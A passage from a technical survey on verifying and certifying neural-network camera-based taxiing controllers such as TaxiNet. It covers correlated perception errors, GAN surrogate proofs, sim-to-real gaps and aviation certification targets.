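The Markov chain draws a new perception error at every step, regardless of the lighting in the previous image. But a shadow usually lasts for the whole run, so if the aircraft's shadow misleads the network in one image, it is likely to cause a similar error in the next.

In the three-move example, the confusion matrix gives the probability of each wrong move, but not the probability of all three happening in the same run. If they all have the same cause, the chance of leaving the taxiway could be as high as 17.2%, the probability of the least likely move, instead of 0.9%. A shadow that makes the heading look too far left could cause all three moves, because each time it would make the controller turn right too much or left too little.

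The difference can be even larger for rare errors. Suppose a shadow spoils 1% of images, and three spoiled images in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, the aircraft leaves the taxiway in about one 30-step run in 36,000. If the shadow instead lasts throughout 1% of runs, the confusion matrix is the same, but the aircraft leaves the taxiway in one run in 100.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested part of this assumption by dividing TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. They built a separate error model for each group and calculated the chance that the aircraft would stray too far from the centerline over 40 steps. For comparison, they built a pooled model that picks bright or dark light afresh at every step. The aircraft had at least a 90% probability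 of starting on the centerline and pointing straight ahead, and the results assume the worst case for the remaining probability.

| Light during the 40 steps | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Chosen afresh at every step | 30.7% |

The pooled failure probability of 30.7% is about ten times too high for a bright day (3.0%) and much too low for a dark one (55.1%), but it is a better guide to the average. The network's heading accuracy was 91% on the bright images, 54% on the dark ones and 70% overall, which implies that about 43% of the images were bright. If the light never changed during a run, the average failure probability would be about 0.43 × 3.0% + 0.57 × 55.1%, or 33%, which is close to the pooled figure. The two averages are close partly because failures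 in the dark are already so common that lasting darkness can't add many more. For rare failures, as in the shadow example, the assumption behind the pooled figure can cause a much larger error.

Dividing the images by brightness also removes only one source of lasting errors. In the model for bright light, errors are still independent from step to step, so the effect of a strong shadow can disappear after one image, and the 3% estimate may be too low. Treating sunny afternoons with a visible shadow as a separate condition would help, but only if someone already knows that the shadow matters.

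Research on cars shows the same problem. *The missing link* (2021) treats errors in locating an oncoming car as independent if rain causes them, but not if the car's reflective surface does, because the surface stays the same from one image to the next. In driving simulations, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate for the vehicle ahead beyond about 75% did not further reduce collisions. The length of the periods without a detection had a much greater effect. A taxiing test should therefore record how long errors last, as well as how often they occur.

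A tester can also avoid assigning a probability to each sequence of errors. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng and Waite (2025) use data to set high-confidence limits on the size of the network's errors, which vary with the system's state. They then calculate every state the system could reach with errors inside those limits. This covers an error that stays at its limit for the whole run, as a shadow might cause, but the calculated range of states can become too wide to be useful. Varying the limits by state helps keep the range narrow.

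## Proving safety with a learned model of the camera

Estimating a failure rate does not settle whether the aircraft would run onto the grass from some untested starting point. Falsification can find such a starting point but cannot rule one out, as a proof can.

Safety is hard to prove because nobody knows how to specify which images a camera might record. Even for the smallest taxiing network, which takes images of 8 by 16 pixels, there are about 10^308 possible images with 256 levels of grey. Julian and colleagues allowed an exactly defined set of small changes to known images, but this set leaves out skid marks and changes of light.

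In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with an image surrogate, a learned model that produces an image for each position and heading. The verifier then has to cover only the surrogate's few numerical inputs.

### Building the surrogate

Katz and colleagues recorded 10,000 X-Plane images with the aircraft up to 11 m from the centerline and turned up to 30 degrees to either side, and shrank them to 8 by 16 pixels. They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator produces an image for a given position and heading, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from recorded ones. The generator is trained to make the discriminator misclassify its images, so they have to become more realistic as the discriminator improves.

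The same position and heading can give different images depending, for example, on whether the aircraft is beside a painted dash or a gap between dashes. The generator therefore has two extra inputs, called latent variables, each between −1 and 1. Training determines how they change the image, without anyone assigning them a meaning.

This generator was too complicated for most verification tools, so the team trained a simpler network, with four layers of 256 units, to copy its images. They had also tried training the simpler network directly against the discriminator, but that version produced only images of the gaps between dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered images that show a dash.

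Finally, they joined the surrogate to the control network, so that the generated image became the control network's input. The joined network has four inputs (position, heading and the two latent variables) instead of 128. In simulated runs from nine starting positions, the aircraft followed similar paths with generated and with recorded images.

### Working one cell forward

The next step divides the ranges of position and heading into 128 parts each, giving 16,384 cells. Each cell is 0.17 m wide and covers 0.47 degrees of heading. For each cell, the verification software finds the smallest and largest steering angles possible across all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. To do this, it passes whole ranges of inputs through the network and calculates bounds that contain every possible output. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the ranges and tries again.

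Take the cell with positions from 4.98 to 5.16 m and headings from 0 to 0.47 degrees, so that the aircraft is about 5 m from the line and almost parallel to it. Perfect estimates would give steering angles between −4.0 and −3.7 degrees. Suppose that errors in the network's estimates widen this range to between −5 and −3 degrees. The steering angle stays fixed for the 20 time steps that make up one second. Using the largest values for one end of each range and the smallest for the other gives:

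| | Now | One second later |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 4.98 to 5.16 m | 4.78 to 5.07 m |
| Heading | 0 to 0.47 degrees | −5.01 to −2.53 degrees |

The new ranges overlap three columns and six rows of the grid, so the aircraft could be in any of 18 cells after one second.

Once the software has such a list for every cell, it marks all cells more than 10 m from the centerline as failures. It then marks every cell that has a marked cell on its list, and repeats this until no new marks appear. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway for as long as it taxis, whatever images the surrogate produces. Because the latent variables can take any values at each step, the proof covers errors that last for the whole run and errors that change at the worst moment, which a Markov chain that draws each error independently does not cover.

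A marked cell may be safe or unsafe, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go. In the example, the heading can reach −5.01 degrees only if the aircraft turns as hard as possible for the whole second. It then ends at most 4.95 m from the line, but the calculated ranges also include that heading at 5.07 m.

### What the proof covers

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The undecided cells on the runway were those where the aircraft starts near an edge with its nose pointing outward. Many of these starts probably lead off the runway. According to the motion equations, an aircraft that starts 9 m from the centerline with its nose 20 degrees outward crosses the runway edge, at 10 m, within a second, even if the network's estimates are perfect.

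They also calculated which cells the aircraft could occupy over time, starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. After 16 seconds, the set had shrunk to a small region near the center and stopped changing, so the aircraft can't leave that region afterwards.

Both results hold only for images the surrogate can produce. The training images came from a 200 m stretch of runway, so the results do not cover a crossing or a misleading stripe elsewhere. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore gives no assurance about the moving shadow that caused TaxiNet's afternoon failures.

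The team also limited the latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, because their first verification results showed that the generator often produced images with artifacts when these variables were near −1 or 1. This leaves 64% of the original combinations. Excluding images that no camera would record is reasonable, but the limit has no physical meaning, so nobody can say which runway conditions it excludes.

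### Does the surrogate match the camera?

To check how much they had left out, Katz and colleagues introduced a recall measure. For each training image, the verification software finds the closest image that the surrogate can produce. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. Recall is the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance of a generated image. Limiting the latent variables reduced recall only a little, and the surrogate had clearly higher recall than the version that had produced only gaps.

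A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from black to white, or all 128 pixels by 0.088 each. That is large for this kind of network, since Julian and colleagues steered an aircraft off the runway with pixel changes of up to 0.028, a distance of at most 0.32. An image can therefore be close to the surrogate's output and still differ from it in a way that affects steering. Recall also weights all pixels equally, and because it is calculated on the training images, it can't reveal conditions missing from them.

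Comparing steering commands would be more direct. A tester could record new images, run the control network on them, and check whether each steering angle falls within the bounds calculated for that cell. An angle outside the bounds would show that the proof doesn't apply to that image. Images with shadows would be an obvious place to start. Passing the test wouldn't prove that the surrogate matches the camera, because the test would cover only a sample of images.

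### Tighter proofs and faster controllers

Cai and colleagues reduced the overestimation in two ways. They kept track of which steering angle goes with which state, which removes impossible combinations like the one in the example. They also calculated two control steps at once, so the software rounds its result up to whole cells half as often. From one starting cell, the new method gave 25 possible cells after two steps, compared with 55 for the original.

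The region in which the aircraft settles shrank from 661 cells to 240. (When they reran the original method, the set took 22 seconds to stop changing, not 16, so the exact time depends on details of the calculation.) Neither paper tested Boeing's 1.5 m limit. To fit within it, the 661 cells would have to span at least 17 degrees of heading, which is hard to reconcile with the small heading errors that Katz and colleagues describe. The 240 cells would need to span only about 6 degrees, so the smaller region could fit.

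The improvement took far more computation. Keeping track of the steering angles took 51 hours of machine time with one step at a time and 3,955 hours with two. The two-step method was most useful when the problem was harder. On a grid with cells twice as wide and twice as tall, only that method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

These proofs assume that the controller updates the steering once a second. A faster controller normally steers better, but it makes the proof harder because the software rounds up more often. At 100 updates a second, an aircraft pointing 5 degrees outward moves less than half a centimetre per update. If it starts near the edge of a cell, it may just enter the next one, and the software then allows for it being anywhere in that cell. After 100 updates, the calculated position can be off by 100 cells, or 17 m, from where it started, while the real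 aircraft has moved less than half a metre.

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) measured this effect on the taxiing system. They obtained a safe result for 90% of the cells at one update a second, 76% at ten and none at 100. They then treated the steering as continuous, replacing the joined network in each cell with a simple linear formula plus a margin for error, and obtained a safe result for 84% of the cells.

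That result is a proof only if the network's output always stays within the margin. Two leading verification tools could neither confirm nor refute this for about 80% of the cells, even though one of them had up to 12 hours per cell. In a few of the cells they could decide, the output fell about 5% outside the margin. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then widened the margins by 10%. 83% of the cells still came out safe, but most of the checks remained undecided. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark for verification tools that uses the same queries.

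### Surrogates without random inputs

The latent variables also cause overestimation, because the verifier has to allow for every image they can produce, realistic or not. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latent variables, so their surrogate produces exactly one image for each state. They tested it on a car-braking task and three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but not on taxiing.

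For each starting cell, they calculated the lowest and highest robustness scores that any run could have. These ranges were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Some of this gain probably comes from leaving out variation that a real camera would show. In taxiing, a surrogate whose only inputs are position and heading can't produce both a dash and a gap for the same state, although Julian and colleagues found that their network was most sensitive at the gaps. Adding the distance along the runway as an input would solve this particular problem but would enlarge the set of states to verify.

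Geng and colleagues also showed that it is risky to judge a surrogate by its images alone. In a task where a car must climb a hill, removing the latent variables made the average squared pixel error about 20 times smaller. However, the car's path with generated images still deviated from its path with real ones by 3.05% of the range of states, compared with 3.52% for the GAN. When they also trained the surrogate to produce images that lead to the same control action as the real ones, the deviation fell to 0.07%. However, such a surrogate suits only one controller, so engineers would need to retrain it whenever they retrain the network.

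### Surrogates with physical inputs

Akinwande and colleagues kept the variation but gave it a physical meaning. In their surrogate for braking with colour images, the latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over that range covers a condition an operator can measure and compare with the system's ODD.

For taxiing, they compared surrogates on images held out from training, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and falls as their patterns of light and dark diverge. Their best model scored 0.904, against 0.855 for a retrained version of the full GAN. The smaller network that Katz and colleagues used in their proof scored 0.849, although its training included the held-out images. But all these images came from the original set of 10,000, so the better surrogate covers no additional weather or times of day. A higher similarity score also doesn't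 guarantee that the network will steer the same way, as the hill-climbing result shows.

Akinwande and colleagues ran their new proof procedure only on the braking task. It begins with falsification, in which the software simulates random starts and latent values in each cell and discards the cell if any simulation ends in a collision. This avoids spending hours trying to prove that an unsafe cell is safe, and in the greyscale version falsification found every unsafe cell. The software then tries a series of proof methods on the remaining cells, each needing more computation than the last. One of the most useful methods works backwards from a collision to show that none of the states the car can reach lead to it.

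Deciding every cell of the greyscale version took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Deciding just over 80% of the cells of the colour version took 550 hours.

Applying this method to the shadow failures would require more than images from sunny afternoons. The surrogate's latent variables scale and shift whole layers of the image, which suits a change in overall brightness but is probably less suited to a shadow that moves across the runway with the sun. Akinwande and colleagues also acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces.

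### Proofs about individual images

A proof of local robustness needs no surrogate, because it starts from a recorded input. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used a verifier called Venus to produce such proofs for two Boeing networks other than TaxiNet. One classifies objects near an aircraft, and the other decides whether to abandon a landing because another vehicle might be in the way.

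For each of 20 images, Venus had two hours to check whether changing every pixel by up to a given amount could change the object classifier's answer.

| Largest pixel change | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Kouvaros and colleagues do not specify the range of the pixel values. If it is 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary digital image. The only size of change for which Venus proved all 20 images robust would then be too small for the camera to record. At 0.01, which would be two to three steps, Venus found a harmful change for half of the images.

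The landing network was much easier to verify. It has only eight inputs, such as the positions and speeds of the two vehicles, and Venus completed each query in less than a second. For 50 situations without a collision, no change within the tested limits made the network predict one. For 50 situations with a collision, the smallest changes tested could stop the network from rejecting the landing in two cases, and the largest could do so in five. Some of these changes may have made the situation safe, in which case continuing the landing would be correct.

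Venus checked single decisions, and Kouvaros and colleagues describe the closed-loop problem as even harder. The taxiing proofs cover the closed loop from thousands of starting cells, but only for a tiny network and for images generated by a learned model of the camera.

### Bounding the error instead

A proof can also leave out images and assume only that the errors in estimated position and heading stay within certain limits. Researchers call these limits a perception contract when they are tied to the actual perception system. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the idea to camera-based landing.

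A simple contract for taxiing could limit the position error to 0.6 m and the heading error to 1.5 degrees. If both estimates are constantly wrong by these amounts, in directions that make their effects add up, an aircraft using the small networks' steering law settles just inside Boeing's 1.5 m limit. Errors that change over time could push it slightly further, so a proof has to consider every possible sequence of errors.

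*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* does this for the taxiing controller that Katz and colleagues used. It calculates the worst error within given limits at each moment, and the starting states from which such errors could take the aircraft off the runway. Wider limits cover more of the network's mistakes but also enlarge the set of dangerous starting states. The paper also uses this method to compare steering laws. One that reacts too strongly to the heading lets the aircraft drift off course while the estimates show it aligned with the centerline.

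In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues derived the limits from the safety requirement. They fitted simple formulas to the network's typical output for each true position and heading. They then calculated the largest range of estimates around that output that still kept the vehicle safe, and confirmed the result with a program checker. They applied the method to a car that keeps to its lane and a robot that drives between rows of corn.

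The proof is valid whatever the camera records, as long as the network's estimates stay within the range. Hsieh and colleagues measured how often they do by running the network on simulated images with different lighting, road surfaces and crops. In some conditions more than 90% of the estimates were within the range, but in others the percentage was much lower. Estimates outside the range aren't necessarily dangerous, but the proof doesn't cover them. Engineers can use the conditions with low percentages to decide where to test next. They can also make the same measurement with images from a real vehicle, though at a higher cost.

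## Whether failures in the simulator occur with a real camera

Almost all the taxiing failures described so far happened in X-Plane. Some of them might not occur with a real camera, perhaps because the simulator draws shadows too dark. Engineers can waste effort repairing these simulator-only failures, and the operator may rule out conditions that are safe. The simulator may also be unable to produce some failures that happen on a real runway. These missed failures are more dangerous because nobody knows to guard against them.

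### Where simulated and real images differ

Either error can arise at any stage between the sunlight and the network's input, or in the aircraft's motion. The table gives plausible examples.

| Stage | Possible simulator-only failure | Possible missed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Light and shadow | Shadows are darker or sharper than real ones | A low sun shines straight into the camera |
| Pavement | The network follows a texture that repeats along the simulated runway | Faded paint, rubber deposits or sealed cracks mislead the network |
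| Water | Puddles reflect like perfect mirrors | Wet asphalt reflects a bright sky and hides the paint |
| Lens | The simulated lens bends straight lines in a way the real one doesn't | Drops, dirt or condensation blur part of the image |
| Exposure | Dawn images are darker than a camera would record them | A bright sky makes the camera darken the runway |
| Compression | Added compression is harsher than the real camera's | Compression removes faint markings |
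| Motion | The simulated aircraft responds too slowly to steering | Vibration or a bending wing moves the camera |

TaxiNet's early-morning failures could well occur only in the simulator. Many real cameras lengthen the exposure in dim light, so the network might receive a brighter but noisier image than X-Plane produces.

The afternoon shadow is harder to judge. The sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so real shadows have soft edges. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a wing 3 m above the ground casts a shadow with an edge blurred over about 11 cm. This blur has little effect on a network that reduces the image to 128 pixels. The shadow's darkness probably matters more, and it depends on how much skylight the simulator adds to the shaded pavement.

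Simulation could miss a failure caused by the camera's mounting. If the camera is twisted to one side, the runway looks much as it would if the aircraft's heading were off by the same angle. With the small networks' steering law, a twist of just over 2.5 degrees could therefore take the aircraft past Boeing's 1.5 m limit on every long run. A search over weather and starting positions would never find this failure if the simulated camera is always mounted straight.

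### Comparing errors on paired images

The most direct way to measure the gap is to record real images along a runway, together with the aircraft's exact position and heading, the time and the weather. The tester then renders the same views in the simulator, runs the network on both sets and compares its errors on each pair. Suppose 1,000 pairs give these invented results, where a large error is a position estimate wrong by more than 1.5 m.

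| | Large error on the real image | No large error on the real image |
|---|---|---|
| Large error on the simulated image | 30 | 20 |
| No large error on the simulated image | 10 | 940 |

Large errors occur at similar rates, on 5% of simulated images and 4% of real ones. But 20 of the 50 large errors on simulated images (40%) don't occur on the paired real images, and 10 of the 40 on real images (25%) don't occur in the simulator. Unpaired sets of images would have shown only the overall rates.

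Comparing simulated and real images by their pixels alone can be misleading. Making every pixel 0.1 brighter has almost no effect on Julian and colleagues' small network, which corrects for average brightness, but much smaller, carefully chosen changes made it steer the aircraft off the runway.

The pairs also have to line up precisely. If the simulated runway is 1 m too far to one side, every pair will show a false difference of 1 m. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) had to solve this problem for *LARD 2.0*, a dataset of landing images from X-Plane, Microsoft's Flight Simulator and three sources of satellite imagery. The same coordinates did not always fall on the same spot in each source, and runway corners were typically a few metres out. The team corrected this by placing a downward-facing virtual camera above each runway end and calculating the corners' positions separately for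 each source.

Paired images test only the network, not the closed loop. A tester has to repeat the simulated failure with a real vehicle to find out whether the network's errors would push a real aircraft off course.

### Replaying simulated failures on a test track

Fremont and colleagues did this in their study of cars. They scanned a test track in California with cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and built a detailed copy of it for a driving simulator. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m.

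About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team chose seven cases to repeat on the track, using a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in the simulator | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight runs that the simulator predicted to be unsafe were unsafe (62.5%), and 14 of the 15 it predicted to be safe were safe (93.3%). If the predictions were no better than chance and the runs were independent, a result this good would occur less than 1% of the time. But both percentages are very uncertain. With only eight runs, the true rate of correct unsafe predictions could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%, and those eight runs repeated only two cases.

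Results also varied between runs of the same case. In the safe case that produced an unsafe run, the smallest distance was 5.85 m in the simulator but 1.94 m, 6.36 m and 5.73 m in three runs on the track. Some of this variation arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

To separate such timing errors from the simulator's own errors, the team took the timings from four track runs and simulated each run five times. They compared the car's paths by their worst mismatch, measured as a single number that combines metres and seconds. Simulated and real paths differed by 5 to 11 on this measure, and repeated simulations differed from each other by 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was good enough to find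 useful tests but not to guarantee how the real car would behave.

This is only indirect evidence about taxiing because the car detected obstacles with lidar. Lidar supplies its own light, so a shadow on the pavement hardly affects it. The car's failures also had different causes from TaxiNet's. The team attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to poor planning, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and only one, which ended in a collision, to a failure to detect the pedestrian. The planning software is the same in the simulator and in the car, so its failures can occur in both even if the simulated sensor data are imperfect. TaxiNet's failures all came from the network's response to images, so the 62.5% figure is weak evidence of how many of them would recur on a real runway.

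Track tests also take a lot of work. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day to do about 25 runs, so a team can check only a few of the failures it finds in simulation this way.

### Evidence from real aircraft

No one seems to have published error figures for TaxiNet on a real aircraft or real runway images, or any attempt to reproduce its simulated failures on either.

The closest known test is Boeing's 2025 trial with a Cessna Caravan. *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* (Warwick) describes the taxiing system as based on machine learning and the trial as part of a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). An EASA conference agenda (2025) calls the project BEACON. According to NASA, the aircraft followed digital taxi instructions to the runway without further input from the pilots. The trial shows that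 the system can work on a real runway, but not how accurate it was or when it would fail. The test site was in pristine condition and Boeing recreated normal airport activity digitally, so the trial is weak evidence about worn or crowded pavement.

Future Transport News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance* reports that a similar camera-based system for landing, from the company Daedalean, flew in Florida in March 2021 with staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on board. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) explains that the project asked whether the system could serve as a backup if GPS failed, and whether Daedalean's development process could meet the FAA's aims for certification. Neither question requires reproducing failures from a simulator with a real camera.

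A road vehicle could make such repeats easier. Airbus (2024) announced an electric truck that can drive along runways and has a copy of an A350 cockpit, external cameras and lidar. The truck could collect real images in many sky conditions without using an aircraft, though its cameras would need to be at the same height and angle as the aircraft's. Airbus plans to end the project with a fully automated gate-to-gate flight in an A350 test aircraft.

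### Training on X-Plane and testing on real photographs

Research on runway detection offers better evidence about X-Plane's images. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained networks to draw a box around the runway in images taken during landing. The training images were 1,000 real photographs from 19 airports, 10,000 X-Plane images from 199 airports, or both. They then tested the networks on real photographs from eight other airports, 200 taken by day and 200 at night. They scored the networks by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the predicted boxes closely match the true ones.

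| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| X-Plane, day only | 59.0 | not reported |
| X-Plane, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real day images plus X-Plane day and night images | 66.8 | 43.4 |

A network can therefore learn something useful from X-Plane's images, even about real nights. However, the networks had already been trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, which Chigot and colleagues think may explain why training on X-Plane alone worked so well. Night scores also stayed far below day scores. This could be because runways are harder to find at night or because X-Plane's nights are unrealistic. Training a network on real night photographs would help to show which explanation is right, but the team kept all of their night photographs for testing.

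The study doesn't show whether a network fails under the same conditions in X-Plane as in reality, because it reports scores only for real photographs. Running the same networks on matching X-Plane images would have shown this. Some measured errors may also come from the labels, which the team calculated from GPS positions and which can be wrong if the equipment is poorly calibrated.

Bougacha and colleagues found that a network trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane images from new airports but poorly on images from all four other sources. They suggest that it had adapted too closely to X-Plane's runway models and textures. The network trained on all five sources had the best average score. The tests used only synthetic images in good weather, so they show how well a network performs on images from a different synthetic source but not how it would perform with a real camera.

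Given this finding, the TaxiNet networks that Fremont and colleagues retrained and tested in X-Plane may pass less often on images from any other source, including a real camera.

The original dataset, *LARD* (2023), includes real landing footage and defines a task in which a network is trained on synthetic images and tested on real footage of the same runways. Using the same runways removes differences between airports, but the real and synthetic images are not matched by position, time and weather.

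### Newer runway simulators

*PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for precision approaches, in which an aircraft follows a closely defined path down to the runway. The simulator produces images from a pair of cameras, simulated motion-sensor readings and the aircraft's true position. A tester can change the light or weather, or put birds in front of the camera, without changing the aircraft's path.

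The team compared the simulator with reality using 404 simulated images and 469 real ones, many of them from online videos. The aircraft's position was often unknown, so they could not pair the images. Instead, they used a general-purpose image network to check whether, for example, a simulated coastal approach resembled real coastal approaches more than real desert, mountain or urban ones. An image passed if it matched its own category better than at least two of the other three.

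Between 90.1% and 94.8% of the simulated images passed in five repetitions of the analysis. The test is lenient, since an image whose categories were ranked at random would pass about half the time. In four of the five repetitions, only 48.8% of coastal images from the middle of the approach passed, which is no better than chance. An image could also pass with the wrong shadows or exposure, because the test assesses the general scene. Zhu and colleagues say that running the same perception system on real and simulated images gives more direct evidence, and that their data can't replace validation in real flight. PASS doesn't yet cover the aircraft's roll along the ground, so it can't be used to test taxiing.

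A simulated scene can also be built from photographs. *FalconWing* (2025) describes an indoor model aircraft whose developers took about 2,000 photographs of its flying area with the same type of camera that the aircraft carries. They turned these into a scene using Gaussian splatting, which represents it as many soft, coloured blobs and can show it from new positions. They compared rendered images with real ones from the same positions, but only by eye.

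For a taxiing test, this method could reproduce the actual paint, cracks and stains of one runway. But a basic reconstruction also keeps the shadows in the photographs, so it would be poorly suited to studying a shadow that moves through the afternoon.

*Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026) uses a drone landing simulator that combines images from the driving simulator CARLA with NASA's model of aircraft motion. Its designers can replace the aircraft model, the sensors or the controller separately, which would help a tester find out whether a mismatch with reality comes from the images or the motion. The paper calls the simulator photorealistic, but a realistic appearance doesn't show that a network will make the same errors with a real camera.

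### When to act on a simulated failure

Given this evidence, a reasonable rule is to reproduce a simulated failure, check that its images are physically plausible and then look for the failure with a real camera.

To reproduce a failure, the tester repeats the run with the same settings, because simulator results can vary, and then with slightly different starting positions. If possible, the tester should also render the scene with different software. The dataset tools of Bougacha and colleagues can do this for landing images, using a single scenario file. A failure that appears with only one renderer may occur only in simulation, but so may one that appears with both, because two renderers can share the same fault.

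The plausibility check depends on the suspected cause. For TaxiNet's afternoon failures, the tester can easily calculate the shadow's direction from the date, time and runway heading. To check its darkness, the tester can photograph real pavement inside and outside an aircraft's shadow and compare the brightness ratio with X-Plane's. For the failures at the runway crossing, an aerial photograph would show whether the markings missing in X-Plane are also missing at the airport. If the simulator's images are wrong, the tester should correct the simulator and rerun the test before retraining the network.

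To check whether a failure also occurs with a real camera, a pilot can steer the aircraft along the same runway under the same conditions while the network only records its estimates, which can then be compared with the true position from accurate GPS. This adds little risk because the network doesn't control the aircraft. If its estimates go wrong in the same way as in the simulator, the failure is real enough to justify a repair or an operating limit. One good pass isn't enough to dismiss the failure. On the car track, both cases that failed in simulation were safe in some runs. If a failure occurs in half of all real runs, a single pass has a 50% chance of missing it, and four independent passes have a 6% chance of all missing it. Until there are enough passes, it is safer to treat a plausible failure as real.

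This procedure can't find failures that the simulator misses, because it starts from the simulator. To find them, engineers have to start from recordings of ordinary taxiing, pick out the images on which the network's estimates are furthest from the GPS position, and recreate those scenes in the simulator. If the network does well on the recreated images, the simulator lacks whatever caused the errors. The engineers can then add the missing feature, as Fremont and colleagues did with their painted tire mark, and search again.

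## What certification requires and what simulation can supply

An aviation authority still has to decide whether a taxiing system is safe enough to approve, even when engineers know which simulated failures also happen on a real runway. Neither EASA in Europe nor the FAA in the United States has finished its rules for neural networks, so the system would face the ordinary rules for aircraft equipment plus a growing set of drafts.

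### How severity sets the target

Certification begins with a functional hazard assessment. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, lists the ways each function could fail, describes the worst effect one could reasonably expect, and assigns each failure a severity class. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously the developers must work. European and US guidance for large aircraft uses these values:

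| Class | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | Assurance level | Software objectives (independent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10^−3 | D | 26 (2) |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possible injuries | 10^−5 | C | 62 (5) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10^−7 | B | 69 (18) |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10^−9 | A | 71 (30) |

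The letters are development assurance levels (DALs). The last column shows the number of objectives in DO-178C, the software standard, and, in brackets, how many of them someone other than the developer must check. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers the safety assessment, and its *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development of the whole system.

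No one seems to have published a severity class for TaxiNet's failures. An aircraft that rolls onto level grass at 5 m/s, about 10 knots, will probably sink in and stop. This would likely damage the nose wheel and close the runway, which would make the failure major. At 25 knots, the aircraft has 6.6 times as much kinetic energy. A ditch or a fuel truck beside the pavement could make leaving it hazardous at either speed, and straying into the path of a landing aircraft could be catastrophic.

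The class also depends on whether the pilots can step in. An aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course takes almost 10 seconds to get from Boeing's 1.5 m limit to the runway edge at 10 m if it is moving at 5 m/s, and less than 4 seconds at 25 knots. An applicant who relies on the pilots has to show that they would notice and react in that time, even while reading a checklist.

If the authority accepts a "major" classification and an average flight lasts two hours, including 15 minutes of taxiing, the target allows an aircraft to leave the runway 2 × 10^−5 times per flight, or once in 12,500 hours of taxiing. The best retrained TaxiNet left the runway in 0.5% of its 30-second runs, or once in 1.7 hours, which is about 7,500 times too often. The comparison is unfavorable to the network because many runs started far from the centerline and no pilot could intervene. But if the authority chose "hazardous"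 instead, the target would be a hundred times stricter.

Certification targets are somewhat easier for smaller aircraft. Under long-standing FAA guidance, a single-engine turboprop as heavy as the Cessna Caravan in the taxiing tests needs level C for a hazardous failure, while a large aircraft needs level B. That difference could determine whether a project is possible, because current proposals for neural networks go no higher than level C.

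### Why a trained network doesn't fit the software standard

DO-178C requires developers to trace each system requirement to software requirements, then to a design and finally to lines of code, and to show by testing that the code meets each requirement. They must also trace the code back to the requirements and justify or remove any line that no requirement explains. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers must also show what the software does with invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

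A taxiing controller fits this scheme well. One requirement states the steering law, a single line of code implements it, and a test checks that a known position and heading give the right steering angle.

The network's code is a few loops that multiply and add, which engineers can trace to a requirement such as "apply the stored weights to the image". But the network's behaviour comes from the weights, and no requirement explains why any one of them has its particular value. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee writing a new standard, identifies this as the gap in existing standards.

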